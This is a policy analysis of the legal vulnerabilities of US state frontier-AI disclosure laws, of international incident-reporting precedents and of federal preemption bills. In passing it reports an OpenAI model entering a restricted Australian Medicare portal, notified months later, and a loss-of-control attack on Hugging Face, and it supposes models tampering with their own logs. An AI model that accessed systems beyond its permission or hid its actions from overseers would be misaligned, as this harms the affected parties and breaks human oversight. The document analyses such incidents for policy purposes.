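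A 2019 federal appeals court ruling gives the attorneys general a useful precedent. The court held that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after giving up its own authority to impose such rules. California's net neutrality law later survived a challenge from internet providers. AI developers are further from the FCC's usual business than broadband companies are.

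The FTC (2026) has proposed a different theory, that the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides any state law that makes a company secretly distort its model's answers. Even if that is right, the theory would not cover SB 53, which does not require any model to change an answer. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests that state transparency rules can arguably coexist with truthful disclosures to users, and the FTC accepts that a prominent disclosure can cure the deception. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. A policy statement also only announces how an agency intends to use its powers, so a judge would not have to follow it.

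### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long read this as an implied limit on state laws, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly bars protectionism, such as a tax that only out-of-state goods must pay. The state frontier AI laws don't favour local companies, and California's applies to several of the state's largest employers.

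Opponents would therefore need another argument, such as the December order's claim that some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". The Supreme Court considered a similar claim in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very cramped pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule because many ordinary state laws have such effects.

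The producers also relied on a balancing test from 1970, under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. They alleged that the law would raise farmers' costs by 9.2 percent, but they lost five to four. Some justices in the majority thought judges had no way to weigh money against animal welfare, while others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden. Six of the nine justices would have kept the test, so AI developers can still use it.

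Challengers would have trouble overturning a state disclosure law over the cost of paperwork, which is small compared with the revenue of the large developers. A state law is more vulnerable when it contradicts another state's law. In the 1950s Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule in 1959. A court could strike down an AI audit rule for a similar reason if a company could not obey it without breaking another state's rule, but Illinois is so far the only state with an audit requirement.

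*Ross* also left open whether a state can directly regulate a transaction that takes place entirely elsewhere and has no connection with the state. The California duty that comes closest to doing this is the confidential filing on internal use, if it covers a model that a Texas company trains in Texas and offers only to its staff there. California could reply that the company does business with Californians and that a model escaping from Texas could harm them. A court that rejected this reply could still uphold the duty to publish a transparency report on a model that Californians use. That duty is much more like a rule on pork sold in California.

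### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is the more serious threat. It limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies share much of that protection. Whether a disclosure law survives often depends on how closely a court examines it.

The lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could require such ads to mention those costs. Under this test, a government can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. If the information is disputed or has little to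 do with what the business sells, the government usually needs a much stronger justification.

A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and what they did about such content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found this part of the law probably unconstitutional because the reports were not advertising and made companies take positions on politically contested ideas in terms chosen by the state. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce those provisions.

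A second case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025, just before the law took effect, arguing that it compelled speech and took the company's trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. The ruling was preliminary, and a company that described its secrets more specifically might do better. SB 53 is less vulnerable to a trade secret claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

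A frontier AI framework falls between the lawyer's advertisement and X's reports. The state chooses the topics, as it did for X, and the developer must explain its policies on each. But the topics are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are less tied to political opinion than hate speech is. The developer is also describing its own product, not its judgments about what other people write. A challenger would reply that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is controversial. The Ninth Circuit's distinction between emissions data and predictions of climate risk strengthens that reply.

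The duties are not equally exposed:

| Duty | What the company must say | Exposure to a free speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts in a transparency report | Release date, intended uses, restrictions | Low |
| Incident report | That an event happened, and why it qualifies | Low |
| Internal-use filing | A confidential summary of its own risk assessment | Moderate |
| Published audit | An outsider's findings about the company | Moderate, because the company may dispute them |
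| Framework and public risk summary | How it judges and limits a future catastrophe | Highest |

Confidentiality helps a state defend a disclosure duty, but a court could still strike the duty down. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general confidential lists of their main donors. That ruling rested on freedom of association, however, and an incident report does not reveal who supports a private group.

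The states' narrow definition of catastrophe also gives them some legal protection. A state that added the EU Code's category of harmful manipulation would have to define when persuasion becomes manipulation, making its law much more like the one X defeated. A state could lower its legal risk further by prescribing fewer topics and asking developers to publish whatever safety policy they have, but companies would then be harder to compare.

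A developer that won a First Amendment case against SB 53 could still face suits like the one California filed against OpenAI in November. According to Johnson, that complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The claim concerns the company's conduct, so a ruling on compelled speech would not resolve it.

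### Foreign affairs and national security

Courts occasionally strike down a state law that interferes with foreign policy even when no act of Congress forbids it. The best-known modern example is a California disclosure law from 1999. It required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. President Clinton then reached an agreement with Germany that favoured settling claims through a voluntary international commission. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four because it undermined the president's approach.

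If a president promised another government that certain AI safety information would stay confidential, a developer could cite *Garamendi* against a state duty to publish it. The December order is much weaker support because the race it describes with "adversaries for supremacy" is a general goal, not an agreement with a foreign country. If such a goal were enough, a president could override almost any state law affecting an important industry. The Court also refused in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) to let a presidential memorandum override Texas procedure, even though the president was trying to carry out an international court's judgment.

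If a federal statute, or a valid order under one, bars a developer from revealing a technical detail, the developer must withhold it even if state law requires publication. This conflict should seldom arise under the state AI laws, because they let developers redact security-sensitive material. Confidential reports to the state could be harder to handle, since a state emergency office may have nobody cleared to read classified information.

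If Congress imposed the disclosure duties, the objections based on interstate commerce and foreign affairs would no longer apply, because the Constitution gives both subjects to the federal government. The free speech and trade secret objections would remain. In 2014, a federal appeals court struck down, on free speech grounds, part of a rule that Congress had ordered on minerals from war zones in central Africa. That part required companies to state publicly that their products had "not been found to be" free of conflict minerals, which the court said made them confess moral responsibility for a war. The court left most of the rule's factual reporting requirements in place. The FTC's proposal for AI could face a similar challenge. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object to describing their models' aims in terms the government prescribes.

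### Federal control without a disclosure law

While its campaign against state laws stalled, the administration found it could control a frontier model's release without new legislation. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said officials were studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS.

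The order Trump signed in June was milder. It set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, in which companies give the government access to models before release to test the models' hacking abilities. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, says this access lasts up to 30 days and notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Separately, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

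On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if the person is in California. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, and they returned on 1 July.

Critics call this licensing without public rules. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its main product overnight may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" test. The Lawfare article also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Bullock objects that officials were caught by surprise and improvised with powers not designed for AI, which may have been legally questionable, and that Anthropic had no due process. Export law makes the lack of due process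 worse, because Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual public comment requirements and the ordinary route to judicial review. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not release details of how the new system works, which makes it hard for the public to judge.

The government has a reasonable case for acting quickly. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) says the export control was temporary and came after Anthropic's partners had reported ways to get around the model's safeguards. Citing people involved in the discussions, it also says Anthropic's leaders had told the White House in March that the system was an "unstoppable weapon". Officials who believed that could not reasonably wait for Congress to pass a law, and publishing the details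 might have shown attackers how to exploit the flaw. A voluntary programme can also change its tests as models improve, which is much harder to do by statute.

These reasons justify secrecy about a particular vulnerability for a few weeks. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the general criteria for stopping a release, the name of the official who decides, or how a company can appeal, none of which would help an attacker. The state laws do not require these disclosures, because they apply to developers. SB 53 cannot make the Commerce Department explain why it took a model off the market, although it can make Anthropic publish its own assessment of that model's catastrophic risks.

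## What could an international reporting duty add?

A treaty normally binds the states that join it and applies to companies only through those states' laws. An international duty to report AI incidents would therefore usually need a national law requiring developers to report incidents to their own government. The government could then pass the information to other countries or to an international body.

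The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, before it had a national law requiring companies to supply the data it would have to report. Its first declarations about chemical plants were due a few weeks later. Companies had no duty to supply the data until Congress passed a statute in October 1998 and the Commerce Department wrote the rules, which took more than another year. The United States submitted the industry declarations about three years late.

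Disease reporting has a more complete chain. According to the CDC, the federal public health agency, local and state health departments send information to the federal level, and one federal operations centre reports to the World Health Organization (WHO). When the United States accepted this duty in 2006, it reserved the right to carry it out in keeping with American federalism, because the states hold much of the power over public health. Reporting to the WHO still depends on federal politics, and President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the organization in January 2025.

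AI has no such chain. California's SB 53 lets state officials share incident reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. No federal office is legally entitled to the reports, and the Constitution bars states from making treaties.

### Warning, comparing and reassuring

News of an AI incident can be slow to cross a border. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

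The damage seems to have been small. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that both sides found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, a claim investigators were still examining in September. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that Albanese questioned the delay and raised "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive.

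None of the three American state laws would have required a report, because nobody was hurt. A treaty could have given Australia a right to a warning, but it would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI knew what its model had done. The government receiving a warning also has to be ready to act on it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says emails and text messages reveal "delays and worries in Canberra".

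Besides passing on warnings, an international body could compare reports from different countries. If an American developer and a Chinese one each found a model tampering with its own logs, each government might assume the cause was peculiar to that company's training. A body that saw both reports would have reason to suspect a more general problem. This comparison only works if the two countries record such events in roughly the same terms.

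Governments can also use reports to reassure each other. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts say an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A quick message that a company had lost control of its agents might prevent retaliation. Only a national government can send that message credibly, so no state disclosure law can replace it.

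### Four reporting regimes and their records

Governments have decades of experience with duties to report dangerous events and activities to one another. Four regimes cover nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks, biological research and chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Biological research | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | International Health Regulations, 2005 version | Confidence-building measures under the Biological Weapons Convention, since 1987 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
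| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | An event that meets two of four criteria, or any case of four listed diseases | Every year | Every year |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the country assesses the event | 15 April | 30 September |
| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | WHO | A UN support unit in Geneva, for the other members | The Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi |
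| Means of checking | None in the treaty, but other countries monitor radiation | WHO asks countries about informal reports | None | A committee reviews the filings, and scientists measure the atmosphere |
| Share complying | Unknown | Unknown for first notices; 43% and 88% of replies on time in two regions in 2019 | About half | Nearly all |

Governments created the nuclear convention because the Soviet Union failed to report the Chernobyl accident promptly. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing in public until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Governments adopted the convention that September. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway accepted it in full on the day it opened for signature (United Nations, 1986), which was enough to bring it into force a month later. An international reporting duty can therefore take effect quickly after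 a disaster.

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", along with nuclear waste, fuel transport and power sources on spacecraft. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Accidents serious enough to trigger the duty are too rare for anyone to calculate a meaningful compliance rate.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The levels in Europe were too low to threaten health, so Russia might have had no duty to report even if Mayak was the source. The American state AI laws have a similar gap for stolen weights.

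The health regulations have a more complex trigger for reporting. Officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread internationally and whether it may lead to travel or trade restrictions. They must report the event if at least two answers are yes. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* gives them 24 hours to report after they complete this assessment, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. The rules legally bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

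The WHO can pick up a rumour or a news story about an outbreak and ask the country to verify it, without waiting for the government to report it. The country should reply within 24 hours. In 2019, countries in the Americas met that deadline for 43 percent of requests and European countries for 88 percent, according to PAHO (2020), the international health agency for the Americas. An earlier report from PAHO (2020) gives 39 and 67 percent for 2018. These figures measure how quickly countries answer requests, not how many outbreaks they never reported.

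The same weakness showed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan from public sources, asked China about it on 1 January 2020 and got an answer on 3 January. Down To Earth's *Countries don’t report disease outbreaks soon enough* reports that the WHO's head has complained of "substantial delays" both in first notices and in replies. A 2024 WHO report still found delays. PAHO notes that the regulations have no effective means of enforcement. The power to ask is still valuable, because a government that might have stayed silent has to either answer or openly refuse.

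The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. To reduce suspicion, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly forms on high-security laboratories, defensive research, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. The commitment is political, so a state that files nothing breaks no law. Until about 2021, fewer than half of the members filed in any year, and the share has since been a little over half.

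A state can also file a false report. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange while it ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. Russia admitted to the programme in its 1992 form, although Western governments thought the admission incomplete. The forms therefore did almost nothing to expose the most serious violation until a new government decided to be more open.

The Montreal Protocol has the best record of the four. Each country reports how much it produced, imported and exported of each listed chemical, and nearly all of the protocol's 198 members do so, though some miss the deadline. In the early 1990s, however, many members reported late, incompletely or not at all.

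But even complete filings can be wrong. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical once common in insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production. They detected the rise by measuring the air, much as testers had caught Volkswagen's diesels by measuring emissions on the road. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions were falling again.

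### Why countries report

The two regimes with yearly deadlines have known compliance rates because anyone can see who has not filed. For nuclear accidents and outbreaks, silence may mean that nothing happened or that a government is hiding something. An AI treaty could reduce this ambiguity by requiring each government to file a return every few months, even if it has no incidents to report. Officials may hesitate to sign a false "nothing to report" because the lie would be on record.

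A fixed date is not enough, since the biological forms have one too. Money explains part of the difference. The Montreal Protocol's fund pays for small ozone offices in more than 100 developing countries, so a named official has the job of completing the form. The health regulations required more of countries and came with much less dedicated money. By the original deadline of June 2012, only 42 countries, or 22 percent of the WHO's members, had the required capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. Funding should matter less for frontier AI, because the few countries with leading developers can afford an office. Countries that receive warnings may still need help to use them.

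The kind of information also matters. A customs office can count tonnes of a chemical, and officials can check the count against another country's trade records, because one country's exports should match the other's imports. The biological forms require officials to describe research programmes, often after consulting several ministries and laboratories. An AI incident report is closer to the biological forms, but governments could keep the first notice simple. The nuclear convention at first requires only the nature, time and place of an accident, with technical details to follow.

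The ozone treaty also gives countries a reason to report. It allows developing countries extra time to phase out chemicals, and in 1994 its members decided that a country could lose that extra time if it did not report the data needed to set its limits. By contrast, a country that files no biological form can still read the forms that others file. An AI agreement could reserve its most detailed analysis for governments that contribute reports. Urgent warnings should still go to every government, since withholding one could hurt people who had no say in their government's decision not to report.

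Finally, countries should not be penalized for reporting honestly. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. Other governments could reasonably conclude that they should delay reporting any new variant they find. A government that reports an AI incident might likewise expect bans on its companies' products, and the company involved might expect lawsuits. Members could promise not to use a prompt report as the only basis for trade restrictions. They should not promise to ignore the underlying conduct, because a careless developer could then avoid the consequences by filing a brief notice.

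### What exists for AI

None of the four international arrangements on frontier AI disclosure or closely related subjects currently requires developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act does, but the EU has its own legislature and courts, which no other group of countries has.

| | Who takes part | What they report | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Their own safety frameworks | None |
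| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | Organisations that volunteer | Answers to a questionnaire on managing risk | None |
| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | States that ratify it | What they have done to carry it out | Binds ratifying states once in force |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Two governments | Serious incidents, not publicly defined | A political agreement that imposes no duty on companies |

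At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a safety framework, say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also said they would share more detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments, but set no timetable for doing so. CSIS ranks the commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared and thinks they probably reflect negotiations with the companies just before the summit.

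Compliance has been moderate for commitments that carry no penalty. Zhu found frameworks from 12 developers, compared with 20 signatories. The Chinese signatory Zhipu AI was not among the 12. The commitments helped establish the practice that SB 53 later made compulsory, which may be their most important effect.

The Hiroshima framework grew out of a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, when Japan held the group's presidency. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs the reporting. Participating organisations answer the same questions about how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD published the first 20 reports in April 2025. They came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Japanese technology companies and some very small firms.

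Answers to a common questionnaire are easier to compare than safety frameworks that each company organises in its own way. But most answers describe an organisation's general practice in its own words. An answer may say that a company hires outside testers without saying which model they tested or what they found. The OECD does not verify the answers, and the reporting framework has no channel for urgent incidents. The reports can show a company how others manage risk, but they are much less useful to an official who needs to know whether a particular model is dangerous.

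The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, produced the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires states to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it in September 2024, but signing alone does not make the main duties binding. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members, and had received none by mid-2025.

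Ratifying the convention would add little to incident reporting, because a government could comply fully without ever telling other governments about an escaped model. Each state must report within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards, on how it has applied the convention. It may choose how to address the risks from private companies, and it need not apply the convention to national security activities.

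The most relevant arrangement is the regular dialogue and "bilateral communication channel" that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to within a week of talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. At those talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' announcements side by side. They are almost identical, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

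CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, but analysts welcomed working groups that might stop disputes from escalating. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not define "incident". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) added that nobody had explained what each side would tell the other.

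Those gaps remained on 17 November, the day before Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what should happen after an alert. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, she wrote.

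The channel could still be useful without a treaty, since two governments that want to avoid a war have good reason to answer each other. But the US government can pass on only what it knows, which depends largely on what developers choose to tell it. China has stronger domestic reporting rules for cyber incidents. Since November 2025, it has required network operators to report serious ones to the authorities, in some cases within an hour, though those rules do not cover every AI incident.

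### Should governments start with an international duty?

The best argument for starting internationally is that few governments would have to agree. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a duty agreed between those two countries could cover much of frontier development. An agreement on disease or carbon emissions, by contrast, needs almost every country. A shared definition would also be easier to adopt now than after ten legislatures have written their own. Companies also have less reason to resist a duty that applies to their foreign competitors too.

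The history of the Montreal Protocol partly supports this argument. American chemical companies began to favour global limits in 1986, in part because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict only them. That threat was believable because a national rule had already banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978. Governments could therefore negotiate a common form and a contact list now, while reports accumulate under national or state laws. A treaty that came before those laws would risk repeating the delay over chemical weapons declarations.

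One objection is that reports could expose sensitive information. A report about stolen weights might show a rival which defences failed, and a report about a hacking model might describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. A short first notice, like the nuclear convention's, would partly address this, because a warning that AI agents are attacking hospital networks can help hospitals without explaining how the model works. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Governments will probably still exclude military systems, as they did with nuclear weapons accidents, and some of the most dangerous incidents may involve those systems.

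Speed is a more serious difficulty, because every link in the chain adds time. The health regulations allow national officials 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify the WHO. Suppose an AI treaty copied that timetable:

| Developer's deadline | Time for the developer | Time for the government | Other countries hear after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York or Illinois | 3 days | 3 days | 6 days |
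| California | 15 days | 3 days | 18 days |

Software agents can do a lot of damage in six days. A treaty could require developers to warn an identifiable victim directly and inform their own government at the same time, so the most urgent warning would not have to go through a government. This requirement would not help when the victim finds out before the developer, as California says happened with Hugging Face.

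For that reason, a right to ask other governments about suspected incidents may be more valuable than a duty to report them. If Chinese officials saw an attack that seemed to come from an American laboratory, they could ask Washington whether a company had lost control of a model, as the WHO asks governments about rumours. The US government would need someone on duty who could reach every large developer at night and get an answer. Neither government has said publicly that its channel will work like this.

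Even a quick answer can mislead. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Joint exercises with invented incidents would be a cheap way to find such misunderstandings before a real incident.

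The last objection is that rivals will not tell each other the truth. Washington has accused Chinese companies of stealing American AI technology, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and competition as continuing obstacles. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. A duty to send a notice falls well short of global governance, since it gives no foreign body power over how a company trains or releases a model.

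Bessent presents the channel as compatible with competition. He has called for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). In November he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government gains if the other retaliates for an attack that nobody ordered. Lim and Kok also found experts who expected cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity.

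The usual precedent is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, which keep a communication line open around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, thinks the model could work for AI if the two presidents avoid its limitations. An important difference is that arms control treaties specified what each centre had to send and when, such as notice of a missile launch, so staff did not have to decide in a crisis whether an event was worth reporting.

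The history of those centres also shows that notices meant to prevent misunderstandings can outlast detailed reporting on weapons. In 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sending the notifications required by New START, the main treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons. It said it would keep giving advance notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Russia was using detailed reports on its forces as leverage, but both countries still wanted to avoid mistaking a test for an attack. An AI channel limited at first to loss-of-control incidents and cross-border attacks would have the same kind of support from both sides.

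## If Congress legislates, should its rule replace state law?

Since May 2025, members of Congress and the White House have proposed at least seven plans for dealing with state AI laws. The first would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules without replacing them. The two latest, both released on 19 November 2026, would create federal disclosure duties and let states go further. Congress had passed none of the plans by early December.

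### What each plan offers in return

House Republicans put the first plan, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, into the 2025 budget bill. It covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, and it created no federal disclosure duty. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that negotiators cut it to five years before the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language that November. They considered adding it to the annual defence bill but left it out.

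In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a list of recommendations for a national AI law. It asked Congress to override state laws that put undue burdens on AI, while leaving states their general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection. The list included nothing like SB 53's duties, and the White House opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

The draft Great American AI Act of June was the first plan to combine preemption of state law with a substantial federal law. Developers would have had duties much like those in California law, and licensed outside auditors would have audited them. For three years, the act would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

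It was unclear exactly which laws that phrase covered. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the Illinois audit law. But the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft would affect the three frontier laws most, and Bullock agrees that it would displace them. The draft barred states from continuing or enforcing such laws, so the newspaper was probably wrong.

Bullock also expects judges to look at what a law does, not only at how a legislature labels it. Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of certain meat. In 2012, the Supreme Court treated the sales ban as an order to slaughterhouses and struck it down. A state rule on chatbots could fail the same way if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI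 systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly Idaho's chatbot safety law.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in the FRONTIER Act but gave the new version no expiry date. It would bar states from regulating three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. State laws protecting minors would stay in force. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the clause as aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315.

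As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill since its referral to two committees on 23 July. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

Senators were negotiating a different bargain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill within days. A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI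 safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Her revision would also keep stronger state laws. It is unclear whether Obernolte, who has sought preemption for much longer than Trahan has supported it, will accept that.

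| Plan | Federal duties offered | State laws displaced | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None on frontier disclosure | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years, later five |
| White House list, March 2026 | None on frontier disclosure | Laws that unduly burden AI | No end date |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Publication, incident reports, licensed auditors | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Three years |
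| FRONTIER Act, July | Publication, incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Developer duties on three listed subjects | No end date |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care; power to block models | State AI laws, with the details under negotiation | Not reported |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Full text to follow | Stronger state laws survive | Not applicable |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency power | Stronger state laws survive | Not applicable |

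The two November plans have very little time. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is still the most useful to examine, because its full text shows how hard it is to match federal duties to state ones. That version is much stronger than the state laws in some respects.

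The best example is the theft of model weights. All three states require a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops that condition, so a developer would have to tell the Commerce Department about a theft before anyone had used the stolen model. Developers would also have to report a loss of control even if it injured no one, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, which California's emergency office decided SB 53 did not cover.

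A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks, which no California official can do. Federal fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continues. A developer that published its framework 90 days late could owe $90 million, compared with $1 million in California if a judge counted the delay as one violation. The Future of Privacy Forum, discussing similar penalties in the June draft, notes that state judges might count several violations in one day, so the gap could be smaller.

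Under the bill, a "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly outside audit of whether it followed its framework. This is close to the Illinois audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether its precautions were good enough. Illinois has no equivalent of this verification.

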